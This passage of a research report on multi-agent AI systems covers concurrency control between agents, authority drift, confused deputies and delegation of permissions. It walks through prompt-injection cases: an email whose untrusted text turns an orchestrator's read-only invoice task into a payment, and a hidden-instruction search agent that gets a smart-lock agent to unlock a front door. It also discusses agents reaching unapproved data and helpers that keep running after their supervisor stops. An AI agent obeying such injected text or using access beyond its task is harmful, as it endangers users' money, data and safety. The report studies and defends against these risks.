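2. When an agent reads something, CoAgent returns the value that belongs to the agent's place in the order. It hides anything written by agents that come later, if necessary by serving a saved copy or by undoing the later writes.
3. A write takes effect on the live system immediately. If an agent that comes later in the order has already changed the same object, CoAgent undoes that change, applies the earlier agent's write and then puts the later change back on top. If the later agent had simply overwritten the object, CoAgent leaves the live value alone and only records the earlier write.
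4. If the write affects something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent puts a notification with the new value into that agent's context before its next step. The agent judges whether the change matters and redoes only the parts of its work that depended on the old value.
5. An action that has no undo, such as a payment or an email to a customer, waits until every earlier agent has finished.

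No agent can finish for good while a notification is still on its way to it.

The fixed order prevents an endless loop of notifications. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8, and A and B are each notified of the other's changes. A would learn that *y* is now 8 and set *x* to 4, B would learn that *x* is now 8 and set *y* to 4, and they would keep halving the values forever. If A comes first in the order, only B is notified. It learns that *x* is 8, sets *y* to 4 and stops.

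In the Kubernetes case, the fixed order put the repair agent first, so it was right not to count geo-canary, which didn't exist yet in that order. Only the canary agent's reading needed correcting. It received a notification when the repair landed, and 6.4 seconds later it had changed the image and left the rest of its deployment alone. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 for running the two agents one after the other and 31.8 for the uncoordinated run, which produced the wrong result. Two-phase locking took 53.1 seconds because of a deadlock. Optimistic control took 63.7 seconds and threw away about 32 seconds of the canary agent's work.

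### How the methods compared on ten workloads

Lyu and colleagues ran ten pairs of tasks, five based on a simulated office and five on faults in a live Kubernetes cluster. Each pair ran ten times under each method. A trial passed if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

| Method | Trials passed | Speed compared with taking turns | Token cost compared with taking turns | What went wrong |
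|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | Reference | 1× | 1× | No conflicts possible |
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5× | About 1× | Conflicts went unnoticed |
| Two-phase locking | Far more than with no coordination | 1.04× | Substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | Far more than with no coordination | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| CoAgent | Within 5% of taking turns | 1.4× | 1.15× | Agents misjudged a notification in 5 of 100 trials |

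Locking therefore lost nearly all the time that concurrency had saved, and optimistic control was slower than running the agents one at a time. CoAgent kept most of the savings. If anything, the comparison favored locking, because Lyu and colleagues let it use CoAgent's registered undos to recover from deadlocks.

As with the canary task, the researchers wrote the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, so the 13% does not estimate how often uncoordinated agents succeed in ordinary work. Each trial also had only two agents, both running the same inexpensive model. CoAgent's advantage over optimistic control would shrink where agents rarely conflict.

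Lyu and colleagues give the job of declaring every tool in advance to another AI agent, the ToolSmith, which may inspect the system but not change it, and which builds tools when the working agents ask for them. Over 71 repair and diagnosis tasks, it built 25 tools. The agent that used them solved 63 tasks, while an agent with unrestricted command-line access solved 45 and took longer. Most of that gain seems to come from the tool list, which worked as a checklist of likely faults, and the test did not involve competing agents. Still, the result suggests that declaring the tools takes a manageable amount of work. The declarations must also be correct, because CoAgent can't send a notification about a write that the ToolSmith failed to declare.

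### Khan's levels of consistency

Full serializability is demanding, so a team may want to know what weaker guarantees provide. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) arranges the possible guarantees in five levels, each of which includes the protection of the levels below it.

| Level | Additional protection | Example of what it prevents |
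|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | – |
| L1 | Against *stale generation*: an agent commits work based on a value that changed while the model was generating | An agent books a flight for 14 June after the traveller has moved the trip to 21 June |
| L2 | Against a *causal cascade*: work survives although it rests on other work that has been withdrawn | A result stays in place after a supervisor retracts the plan behind it |
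| L3 | Against *tool-effect reordering*: actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent gave | Customer traffic goes to a database before the database exists |
| L4 | Against a *phantom tool*: an agent calls a tool that somebody has removed since the agent planned the call | An agent calls a payment service that the company has switched off |

Stale generation has an exact definition. Agent *i* reads an item at time rᵢ and commits at time wᵢ. A different agent *j* writes to the same item at time wⱼ. The anomaly occurs if

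rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ

and the value that *j* wrote differs from the one that *i* read.

"Verified" means that a proof-checking program has confirmed Khan's proofs that the detectors find these patterns and that the protective software prevents them. The proofs rest on stated assumptions, including that the programming language's own locks work correctly. Khan has run software for L1 and L2 with real AI agents. The evidence for L3 and L4 comes mainly from artificial schedules, although Khan also reproduced the database example with simulated tools in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. The log that a developer would inspect listed the actions in the right order even when they had taken effect in the wrong order.

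Khan measured stale generation with GPT-4o agents on three workloads, running 100 sessions of each with no protection against it. It occurred in 100% of sessions when an editor and a reviewer shared a document, in 35% when three agents handled a support ticket, and in 1% when one agent planned and another carried out the plan. Khan engineered the two extremes by having the editor and reviewer both read the document before either wrote to it, and by having the planner and executor work strictly in sequence. The figures show that the detector can tell such workloads apart, but Khan warns against reading them as rates for real deployments.

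How common these failures are seems to depend mostly on whether agents share data they can all change. Khan ran the detector on execution records that Cemri and colleagues had collected, and found no stale generation in the 600 it could process, about half of the public set. Few of the recorded systems, however, had agents that read and rewrote the same data. In scenarios modelled on published framework examples, stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 without one.

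Even then, a stale value may not affect an agent's decision. Khan replaced the stale value with the fresh one and checked whether each agent's decision changed. The reviewer, which assessed the document, changed its decision in all 43 cases. The engineer, which had other information to go on, changed its decision in 18 of 33 cases, and the editor, which was writing new text, changed its decision in none of 100.

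### How expensive is prevention?

The costs Khan reports look far lower than those reported by Lyu and colleagues. Locking raised the cost of the support-ticket workload by 62% on GPT-4o and by 124% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made little difference on the other two. Khan detected no overhead between sessions from *snapshot isolation*, a form of optimistic control, though in a more sensitive comparison it used about 8% more tokens on one workload.

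This is partly because Khan's software sometimes prevented a conflict by dropping an agent's work. In the editor-and-reviewer workload, both methods discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session, which removed the stale review but left the document without one. Snapshot isolation also let 3% of support-ticket sessions through, because it didn't check agents that only read and then passed on a conclusion. Khan's cost figures appear to be for this weaker version, although the paper labels them as a stricter one.

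The rest depends on how often agents conflict. In a separate test that deliberately varied competition, optimistic control increased token use by about 1.08 times the abort rate, or roughly one repeated generation per abort. At an abort rate of 10%, that is about 11% more tokens. Lyu and colleagues built their tasks so that nearly every trial contained a conflict, which raised their overhead. The two studies are therefore compatible, and a company can measure its own abort rate to see which is closer to its situation. The amount of work each abort discards also matters. Khan's GPT-4o sessions took seconds, while an agent that has been running for hours can lose far more work when it has to retry.

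Sometimes prevention takes only a small change, but getting every component to agree on that change can be harder. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, users saw a to-do list while the agent worked, but the list vanished when it finished. A later step had written an empty value over the list, and the framework kept the last write by default. Khan reproduced the fault with two to-do items, both of which disappeared without an error message. With a rule that merged new values into the list, both survived. But the rule then clashed with another component that had declared the same list in a different format, and removing the rule brought the original fault back.

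Khan found the same kind of loss in Letta, a system that lets several agents share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, four agents tried to add a step to a shared plan at the same time. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared, which is consistent with only one write surviving each round. Letta's documentation warns of this and advises giving each agent its own section.

### Where these methods stop working

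CoAgent's guarantee holds only if agents judge their notifications correctly. Five errors in 100 trials is a good result for an inexpensive model, and Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, but the tasks were short. If an agent had a 5% chance of misjudging each notification and received 20 during a long job, it would have about a 64% chance of making at least one mistake. The protocol would not catch these mistakes, because it leaves the decision to the agent.

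An undo restores a setting, but it can't reverse what happened while the setting was wrong, such as customers failing to place orders. Actions that can't be undone have to wait for every earlier agent, which in a mixed deployment can again mean waiting for a developer to return from lunch. The example company can't recall a program that customers have installed, so if its editing assistant came before its release agent in the order, one unanswered approval would hold up the release. Lyu and colleagues didn't test agents that wait for people or agents that start at unpredictable times.

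Ordering the agents also cannot help when their tasks are incompatible. If the release waits for the ticket and the ticket waits for the release, the work will stall whichever agent goes first. Lyu and colleagues explicitly assume that each agent would succeed in every possible order, and they treat any other case as a mistake in the specification.

Finally, both studies assume that participants follow the rules. CoAgent can only coordinate actions that pass through its registered tools, so a developer at a terminal, or another vendor's agent with its own login, can change things without triggering a notification. Khan excludes hostile agents and notes that a malicious write looks just like a genuine one in the log.

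## How does one system end up using another's permissions?

Coordination methods such as CoAgent control when an agent's change takes effect, but permissions determine whether the agent can make that change at all. Those permissions often allow more than the administrator intended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem *authority drift*. By the time a request reaches a tool, the permission behind it has become broader, longer-lived or harder to trace to a person than the one originally granted.

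### Shared accounts, borrowed logins and lost limits

Several agents may log in through one service account. That account needs every permission that any of the agents needs, so each agent gets all of those permissions. If the example company ran its triage agent and release agent under a single account, the triage agent could publish software directly. The log would show the same account name for both agents, which would make it hard for the company to investigate afterwards. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, lists shared credentials among the reasons an organisation can fail to trace an agent's action to an accountable person.

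An agent may instead work under its user's own login. If a developer's account can read customer records and send email, an assistant using that login to rename a function can do both too. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, narrows this somewhat because its tokens carry *scopes*, such as permission to send email. But Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary scopes don't specify the task, the permitted recipients or the relevant documents.

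Limits can also disappear when one agent passes a task to another. Many systems have an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides up a request and gives the parts to *sub-agents*. The orchestrator may describe the task only partly, and the sub-agent may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. A sub-agent that only has to summarise a document may also have permission to change it, unless something removes that permission when the task is passed on.

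An agent's access can grow while its code stays the same. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that was approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments. A company that reviews permissions only when it deploys new code would miss the change.

Excess access seems to be common, though the evidence comes from 1Password, which sells password-management software. The company surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, agents reached data they weren't approved to access at about four in ten organisations. Some 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended, and about a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had suffered a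 breach or security incident tied to non-human accounts with too many permissions.

These are self-reports, and 1Password is building a service that issues credentials to agents. Respondents can compare access with approval only if their company records both, and one network administrator described the audit trails for non-human accounts as "basically nonexistent", so the true figure could be higher or lower. Non-human accounts also include ordinary service accounts, so the 33% does not measure how often AI agents cause incidents. The published figures also do not separate access that an agent held itself from access that it gained through another system.

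### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its permissions without anyone stealing a password or breaking a rule. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in its own file in a system directory called SYSX. The engineers gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX so that it could update its statistics.

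The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler was meant to use the customer's authority to write the debugging output and the engineers' authority to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one to use for each file. The obvious fixes don't work well. Banning all output to other directories would have removed a feature that customers had good reasons to use. A ban that covered only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to update it for each new sensitive file.

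The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when the engineers later gave it permission for SYSX, and they could have noticed this only by checking every case where the compiler wrote a file. An organisation that gives an existing agent one more permission has a harder task, because nobody can list all of an agent's actions in advance.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn the idea into a formal condition. They represent permissions as a graph whose points include users, agents, files and databases. *R* is the set of arrows, and an arrow (*a*, *b*) means that *a* may access or influence *b*. Suppose an agent accesses a target while working for a logged-in user. The agent is a confused deputy if

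(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

This happens when an agent uses its own access to act for a user who lacks that access. In their example, an employee who can't access the human resources database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, so if it runs the query, the employee gets data that the permission system was supposed to withhold. Hardy's customer is in the same position, with the billing file as the target.

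How well the condition works depends on how finely the organisation defines its targets. An employee who asks for their own payslip may also have no direct access to the database, so the condition would flag a legitimate request. If each person's record is a separate target, and each employee has an arrow to their own, the condition flags only the request for everyone's salary.

Checking the employee's identity would not help, because the employee is who they claim to be. Siu and colleagues classify the salary case as a failure of *source authorization*, yet their formal test for that property is whether an instruction came from an authenticated source, which the employee would pass. A system also needs to check what the person is allowed to access.

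The request can also come from another agent instead of a user. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that lacks a permission and asks a second agent, which has it, to act, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. This can also happen with conventional software, but they consider language models especially susceptible because training generally doesn't teach the models to question the authority of whoever gives an instruction. In some systems, the agent without the permission can also configure and launch a helper to take the forbidden action.

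### How a read-only task becomes a payment

Surapani and colleagues trace a confused deputy through six steps. The path is an illustration and not a record of an incident.

| Step | What happens | Does the read-only limit still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise invoices from an inbox | Yes |
| 2 | The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text | Yes |
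| 3 | The text asks for a further action, such as a payment or the forwarding of data | Yes, because no agent has acted on it |
| 4 | The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit | **No. The limit disappears here** |
| 5 | A tool receives a valid credential and carries out the action | No |
| 6 | The service behind the tool confirms who is calling, but can't determine that text in a message caused the call | No |

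The orchestrator makes two mistakes at step 4. It treats the text of a message as a task, and it passes on that task without the user's limit. If it had included the limit, the finance sub-agent would have had grounds to refuse, despite the first mistake. The credential at step 5 is genuine, and it doesn't show that the user wanted only a summary.

The missing information is also hard to recover at step 6. Surapani and colleagues find that the large cloud providers' access controls can restrict which tools an agent calls. But the service being called receives the agent's identity, not the limits a particular user set for a particular task.

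The first of the two mistakes looks plausible given the 1Password survey, in which 47% of developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions in a web page, document, email or tool output. The published results don't show how many of those agents then passed the instructions to another agent.

Whether this case counts as a confused deputy depends on the definition. The payment meets Siu and colleagues' condition if a clerk without payment rights asked for the summary, but not if a finance manager who can make payments asked for it, even though the same unwanted payment goes out. Siu and colleagues would classify the manager's case as indirect prompt injection, because the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the payment didn't serve the manager's task.

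Surapani and colleagues use the term "confused deputy" more broadly, to include prompt injection, in which an agent uses the user's authority to follow instructions in untrusted content. This broader definition is more useful for a mixed deployment. A reviewer who compared the agents' permissions only with the manager's would find nothing excessive and would miss that anyone able to send an email might be able to start a payment.

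### Calculating effective authority

The example company has no orchestrator, and the triage agent never sends the release agent a task, but it still influences releases through the build cache. Reid and colleagues say that confused deputies between agents can occur only where agents can delegate tasks, which seems too narrow given this influence. A calculation of the company's risks has to include it.

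For any system *x*, let *P*(*x*) be the set of permissions that *x* holds itself. Let *C*(*x*) be the set that contains *x* and every system that *x* can cause to act, whether directly or through a chain of other systems. Sending a task counts as causing a system to act, and so does changing a file or label that the system acts on. The effective authority of *x* is then the union of all their permissions:

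*E*(*x*) = ⋃ *P*(*y*), for every *y* in *C*(*x*).

For the triage agent, the calculation has four parts:

- *P*(triage) = {read source code, read cache, write cache, read tickets, label tickets}
- *P*(release) = {read source code, read cache, read labels, publish}
- *C*(triage) = {triage, release}
- *E*(triage) = {read source code, read cache, write cache, read tickets, label tickets, publish}

Reading tickets includes reading their labels, so the only added permission is "publish", which is the most consequential one in the company. The table shows the result for all three systems, counting only what one system can cause another to do without a person's approval.

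| System | Permissions it holds | Systems it can cause to act | Added effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing assistant | Read source code, cache and tickets; change source code after approval | None | None |
| Triage agent | Read source code; read and write the cache; read and label tickets | Release agent | Publish software |
| Release agent | Read source code, cache and labels; publish software | None | None |

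The editing assistant looks harmless in the table only on the assumption that developers catch every bad edit. If the company also counts routes that pass through an approval, the editing assistant can affect publishing, because the release agent can publish approved edits without further review. The triage agent may also be able to influence the source code, because the editing assistant uses cached files when it runs tests. A company can do the calculation both ways to see how much its safety depends on developers catching bad edits.

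The union can exaggerate an agent's influence. Suppose the company removes the triage agent's write access to the cache. The agent can still label tickets, and an urgent label holds back a release, so the formula still adds "publish". But the agent can now affect only the timing of a release, which is much less dangerous than changing its contents. An administrator therefore needs to record both which systems are connected and what each can change about another's actions.

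The union of permissions can also leave out what a system can infer. Surapani and colleagues note that a personal assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer relationships that none of these sources reveals by itself. The assistant is allowed to read each source, but no permission covers the inferred relationships, so the union doesn't include them.

### What the take-grant model adds

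Computer scientists were asking what permissions can lead to long before AI agents. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, which informal arguments about security often overlook. Their *take-grant model* represents a system as a graph of active *subjects*, such as users, and passive *objects*, such as files. The arrows between them carry rights. Besides reading and writing, Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, describe two rights that move other rights around:

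- If *x* has the *take* right over *y*, and *y* can read *z*, then *x* can acquire the right to read *z*.
- If *x* has the *grant* right over *y*, and *x* can read *z*, then *x* can give *y* the right to read *z*.

Subjects can also create new subjects and objects, and remove rights. An algorithm can determine whether any sequence of such steps would give *p* a particular right over *q*. It runs in *linear time*, meaning the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

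At the example company, no system has take or grant rights over another, so the algorithm would correctly show that the triage agent can never acquire the right to publish. But the triage agent doesn't need that right to change what the release agent publishes.

Bishop and Snyder extended the model to cover this gap. They call access *de jure* when a user holds the right to it, and *de facto* when the user gets the information anyway, usually with help from others. In their example, Baker can't read Charlie's file, but both can read and write a shared mailbox. If Charlie copies the file into the mailbox, Baker can read the copy without acquiring a right to the original.

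Their main analysis is about reading, but they show that the same results hold for writing if the two rights change places. The build cache then works like the mailbox:

1. The triage agent can write to the cache and the release agent reads from it, so the triage agent can in effect write to the release agent.
2. The release agent can write the published program, so the triage agent can in effect write to the published program.

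The effective-authority calculation is closer to this de facto analysis than to the original take-grant model, but it is only an illustration. Bishop and Snyder track the movement of rights and information under exact rules, while the calculation's union covers any permission and any kind of influence. The calculation also doesn't establish that the release agent would accept a given file.

Bishop and Snyder assume that everyone on a path cooperates fully, which they suggest may be prudent but is perhaps not very realistic. They also suggest that the number of cooperators could indicate how likely a transfer is, since many are harder to enlist than a few. That makes sense when the cooperators are people, but the release agent cooperates just by doing its normal job, because it reuses any suitable file it finds. For unsupervised agents, the worst case of full cooperation may therefore be close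 to the ordinary case. The number of people who would have to approve something along the path is probably a better guide to the likelihood of a transfer than the number of systems.

Bishop and Snyder's extended test also runs in linear time, so computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An accurate graph is harder to obtain. Surapani and colleagues describe *shadow agents*, which can use tools but have never been registered by the organisation. These agents may work through shared keys or permissions that an employee gave them, and an administrator who doesn't know they exist can't include them in the graph.

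### Helpers that outlive their supervisor

A graph can also go wrong when an agent stops. Reid and colleagues describe *orphaned instances*, helpers that keep running after somebody has stopped the agent that launched them. Nothing supervises them, and the organisation may not know they exist. This can happen only where agents can launch other agents. Reid and colleagues take it as a sign that the organisation isn't properly tracking its agents' identities and when they start and end.

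Suppose the triage agent launches a helper to build an old version of the program. An administrator then finds a suspicious ticket and shuts the triage agent down. If the helper has its own credential for the build service, it can keep writing to the cache, and the release agent can keep using that content in the releases it publishes.

An expiry date on the helper's credential would eventually close that route, but Surapani and colleagues point out that a credential can outlast its task, or expire halfway through and force the agent to obtain a new one. Reid and colleagues add that, in a long chain of delegated tasks, withdrawing a permission has to interrupt agents that are already working. A helper that checked its permission only at launch would continue with the build after that permission was withdrawn.

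## How can permissions stay separate when agents pass work to each other?

In the invoice example, a read-only task became a payment because the orchestrator passed on the work without the user's limit. To prevent this, the task has to include the limit in a form that the agents can't remove, and the service that carries out the action has to check it.

### Credentials that name the agent and the person

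An organisation can start by giving each agent its own account, so that it can withdraw the triage agent's access without stopping the release agent. But if a log shows only a service account, investigators still can't tell who authorised an action or why, as Michael Scott, security chief at the data company Immuta, points out in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. Scott also argues that an agent deserves less trust than the person it works for, so it shouldn't inherit all of that person's access.

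OAuth's *token exchange* lets an agent trade its token for a new one that records the person and each agent in the chain. However, the standard doesn't compute and enforce a narrower permission at each step (Muruaga, 2026, *Bounded Agents*). A token could correctly show that the finance sub-agent is acting for a manager through an orchestrator, and still allow the payment.

Whom an agent acts for is less clear when no person started it. A customer's ticket starts the triage agent, but the company wouldn't want the agent to treat that customer as its user. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of many agents, requires every run to have either an originating intent or an explicitly declared system objective. The triage agent's credential could therefore name a standing task, such as labelling new tickets, and the employee responsible for it.

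### A delegation that shrinks at every step

*Attenuated delegation* means passing on a task with no more permission than the task needs and never more than the delegator holds. Muruaga represents a permission scope as four sets: the allowed resources *R*, the allowed types of action *A*, the allowed classes of data *D* and the forbidden combinations of actions *X*. Combining two scopes gives

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

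Each time one agent passes work to another, software outside the AI model combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the receiving agent's role. The handoff can't add permissions or remove prohibitions.

Suppose an engineer at the example company asks the triage agent whether a reported bug exists in version 3.2. The triage agent asks a helper to build that version, and the helper asks a test runner to test it.

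| Who holds the permissions | Read the ticket | Read the source of 3.2 | Build in a temporary folder | Run tests in that folder | Publish | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Step 1: triage agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 60 minutes |
| Step 2: build helper | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 20 minutes |
| Step 3: test runner | No | No | No | Yes | No | 5 minutes |

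Text from the ticket could still reach the test runner through the instructions that the other agents write, but the test runner couldn't publish anything even if that text contained an order to do so. None of the three agents can write to the shared build cache for this task, so the job leaves nothing there for the release agent to pick up.

These limits work only if the build service enforces them. When the test runner asks it to run the tests, the service must check that:

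1. the caller is the program that received this token, and not someone who stole it;
2. the token hasn't expired, and it covers the requested action and folder;
3. each delegator signed its step, and no step widened the scope before it;
4. nobody has revoked any step in the chain; and
5. the original grant came from the company's own permission system.

In *AgentCap* (2026), a verifier checks the delegation chain from the last token back to the first. It never relies on earlier results, because someone may have revoked a step since. AgentCap also limits which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long the chain may grow. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal without experiments, would restrict which permissions each agent may grant. An agent may be able to use a permission well without being able to judge whether another agent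 should have it.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two ways to narrow a token's permissions as agents delegate work. A central server can issue a narrower token at each step, or the holder can restrict its own token without contacting the issuer. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses the second method because a server that every delegation must contact can become a bottleneck. A central server presumably makes it easier, though, to log delegations and find the tokens that need revoking.

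Neither method is a finished standard for long chains. *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace a request back to the person who started it. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a US government standards project page, still invites comments. Surapani and colleagues caution that the agreement on attenuation is an intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

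### What current frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ask whether an agent can exceed its delegated authority when an attacker fully controls its model's output. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions through prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent. From these they derive eight requirements:

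- authority that traces back to a person;
- narrower permissions at each step;
- credentials that work only for their holder;
- short lifetimes;
- automatic replacement of keys;
- revocation that spreads promptly;
- tamper-evident logs; and
- permission decisions outside the model.

They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of two other agent frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. By default, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements. None is presented as an authorisation system, so developers have to add these protections.

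MCP did better because it has short-lived credentials and ties each token to one server, so a thief can't use it at another. But it doesn't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another. The paper's two summaries of MCP conflict on key replacement, revocation and logging, so a company would need to check those points in the specification. It would also need to check its own servers, because a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers cited by Dantuluri and Sundi found that over 40% exposed tools with no authentication.

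The researchers then built a *broker*, a program between agents and tools that issues a narrower token at each delegation and checks every call. It blocked all four threats and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared a broad token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model's response time.

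The 1.5 figure reflects how small the simulated tasks were. The comparison system had none of the eight protections, so it was almost certain to fail. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They didn't test the broker with a live model, so it isn't clear how often such narrow permissions would stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. The broker also fails if a thief can present the victim's identity along with its token.

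### The smart-lock attack and a defence

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, show what can happen when one agent accepts another's request without such checks. Their example uses AIOS-AutoGen, a system in which each agent's messages go to all the others. A user installs a third-party web browser application whose search agent has hidden instructions to request opening the front door before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but when the user searches for something, it broadcasts the request and the trusted smart-lock agent unlocks the door.

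Ji and colleagues also found that even a non-malicious search agent would pass on the request if an attacker had planted it in content the agent retrieved. They reproduced attacks of this kind on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents message one another directly.

Their defence, SEAgent, uses *mandatory access control*, in which a central set of rules applies whatever the individual agents decide. It builds a graph of each round of work, with users, agents, tools and databases as points and the information that passes between them as arrows. Each tool has five labels:

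- what it acts on (local, external or physical);
- what it does (read, write or execute);
- how sensitive the action is (low, moderate or high);
- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered; and
- whether its output is general or personal.

Agents are labelled trusted or unfiltered, and databases also have a privacy label.

A policy consists of a path through the graph, a condition on the labels, and a decision to allow, deny or ask the user. The policy for the smart lock denies any path that runs from an unfiltered agent through another point in the graph to a tool above low sensitivity. The search agent is unfiltered and the unlocking tool is highly sensitive, so SEAgent blocks the call even though the request comes from the trusted smart-lock agent. Three other policies cover paths from unfiltered tool output to a consequential action, from sensitive personal data to an email, and from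 unfiltered database content to any tool above low sensitivity.

After each round, SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' context. If a later request needs something from an earlier round, a memory component restores it together with its origin, so old untrusted text can't be treated as new and safe.

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT on two public collections of test attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. IsolateGPT is an earlier defence that isolates tools from one another. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

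| Attack | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tool output causes a harmful action (InjecAgent) | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned tool output causes data theft (InjecAgent) | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned database causes a harmful action (extended InjecAgent) | 50–80% | 43–55% if the planning component reads it; 3–6% if a tool component does | 0% |
| Poisoned tool output in banking, travel and office tasks (AgentDojo) | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

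The perfect scores depend on correct labels, and the researchers wrote the policies for these same types of attack. They have less evidence on confused deputies because they found no large test collection and relied only on the smart-lock case.

Ji and colleagues intend SEAgent's policies to cover indirect paths, but their published algorithm checks only paths the same length as the policy's pattern. Read literally, it would miss a request that passed through two intermediate agents instead of one. SEAgent would then let the request through, because it allows anything that no policy matches.

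Labels can also be wrong or out of date. An AI model and human reviewers agreed closely on most labels for 80 tools (Cohen's kappa 0.95) but less well on sensitivity (0.77). The model rated a web navigation tool as low sensitivity, while the reviewers rated it as moderate because it could lead users to phishing sites. If the model's label had stood, the policies wouldn't have applied to that tool. Labels also don't change during a run, so a trusted agent keeps its label even after an attacker misleads it.

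#### The cost to ordinary tasks

With the memory component off, SEAgent had little effect on tool-call accuracy in a test of single agents. Accuracy rose from 70% to 75% on one-tool tasks and from 63% to 68% on tasks with at least three tools, but fell from 79% to 71% on two-tool tasks. SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so that change would give attackers a way in.

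With the memory component on, average accuracy fell from 73% to 68%, which the researchers call a modest difference. But accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%, and one-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8. The extra time comes mostly from fixed overhead that matters less in long conversations.

In tests with teams of agents, SEAgent used 32% fewer tokens on travel tasks and 39% fewer on mortgage tasks, and it completed slightly more travel tasks and noticeably more mortgage tasks. But Ji and colleagues had switched off the policies for these tests because the tools were simulated, so the results don't show how often the policies would block legitimate cooperation between agents. That is the drawback that matters most to a company whose agents pass work to each other.

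### Permissions for one task at a time

An agent's role may cover far more than its current task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to a persistent agent identity. A person or system then has to work out which permissions each task needs, but *CAPMAS* argues that no finite list of permissions can cover everything people might ask for in ordinary language.

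Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests a system that grants a permission only if three checks agree:

- A *role ceiling* lists everything that a department's agents may ever have.
- A *task classifier*, a small AI model, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- A *prohibition layer* removes a permission when it would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and sending web requests. Departments whose work requires a combination can be exempt.

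Noyan used 600 synthetic tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 types of permission. Each permission scored 1, 2 or 3 points for risk, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure score of 31. On 100 tasks held back from training, the role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of that exposure. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. The prohibition layer removed nothing more, because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination.

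The 84.4% includes permissions that tasks needed. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and the ceiling raised this to 23%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No setting of the classifier met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. In a mixed deployment, a missing permission gives a developer who is already approving edits one more question to answer, but it may stop an unsupervised overnight job until morning.

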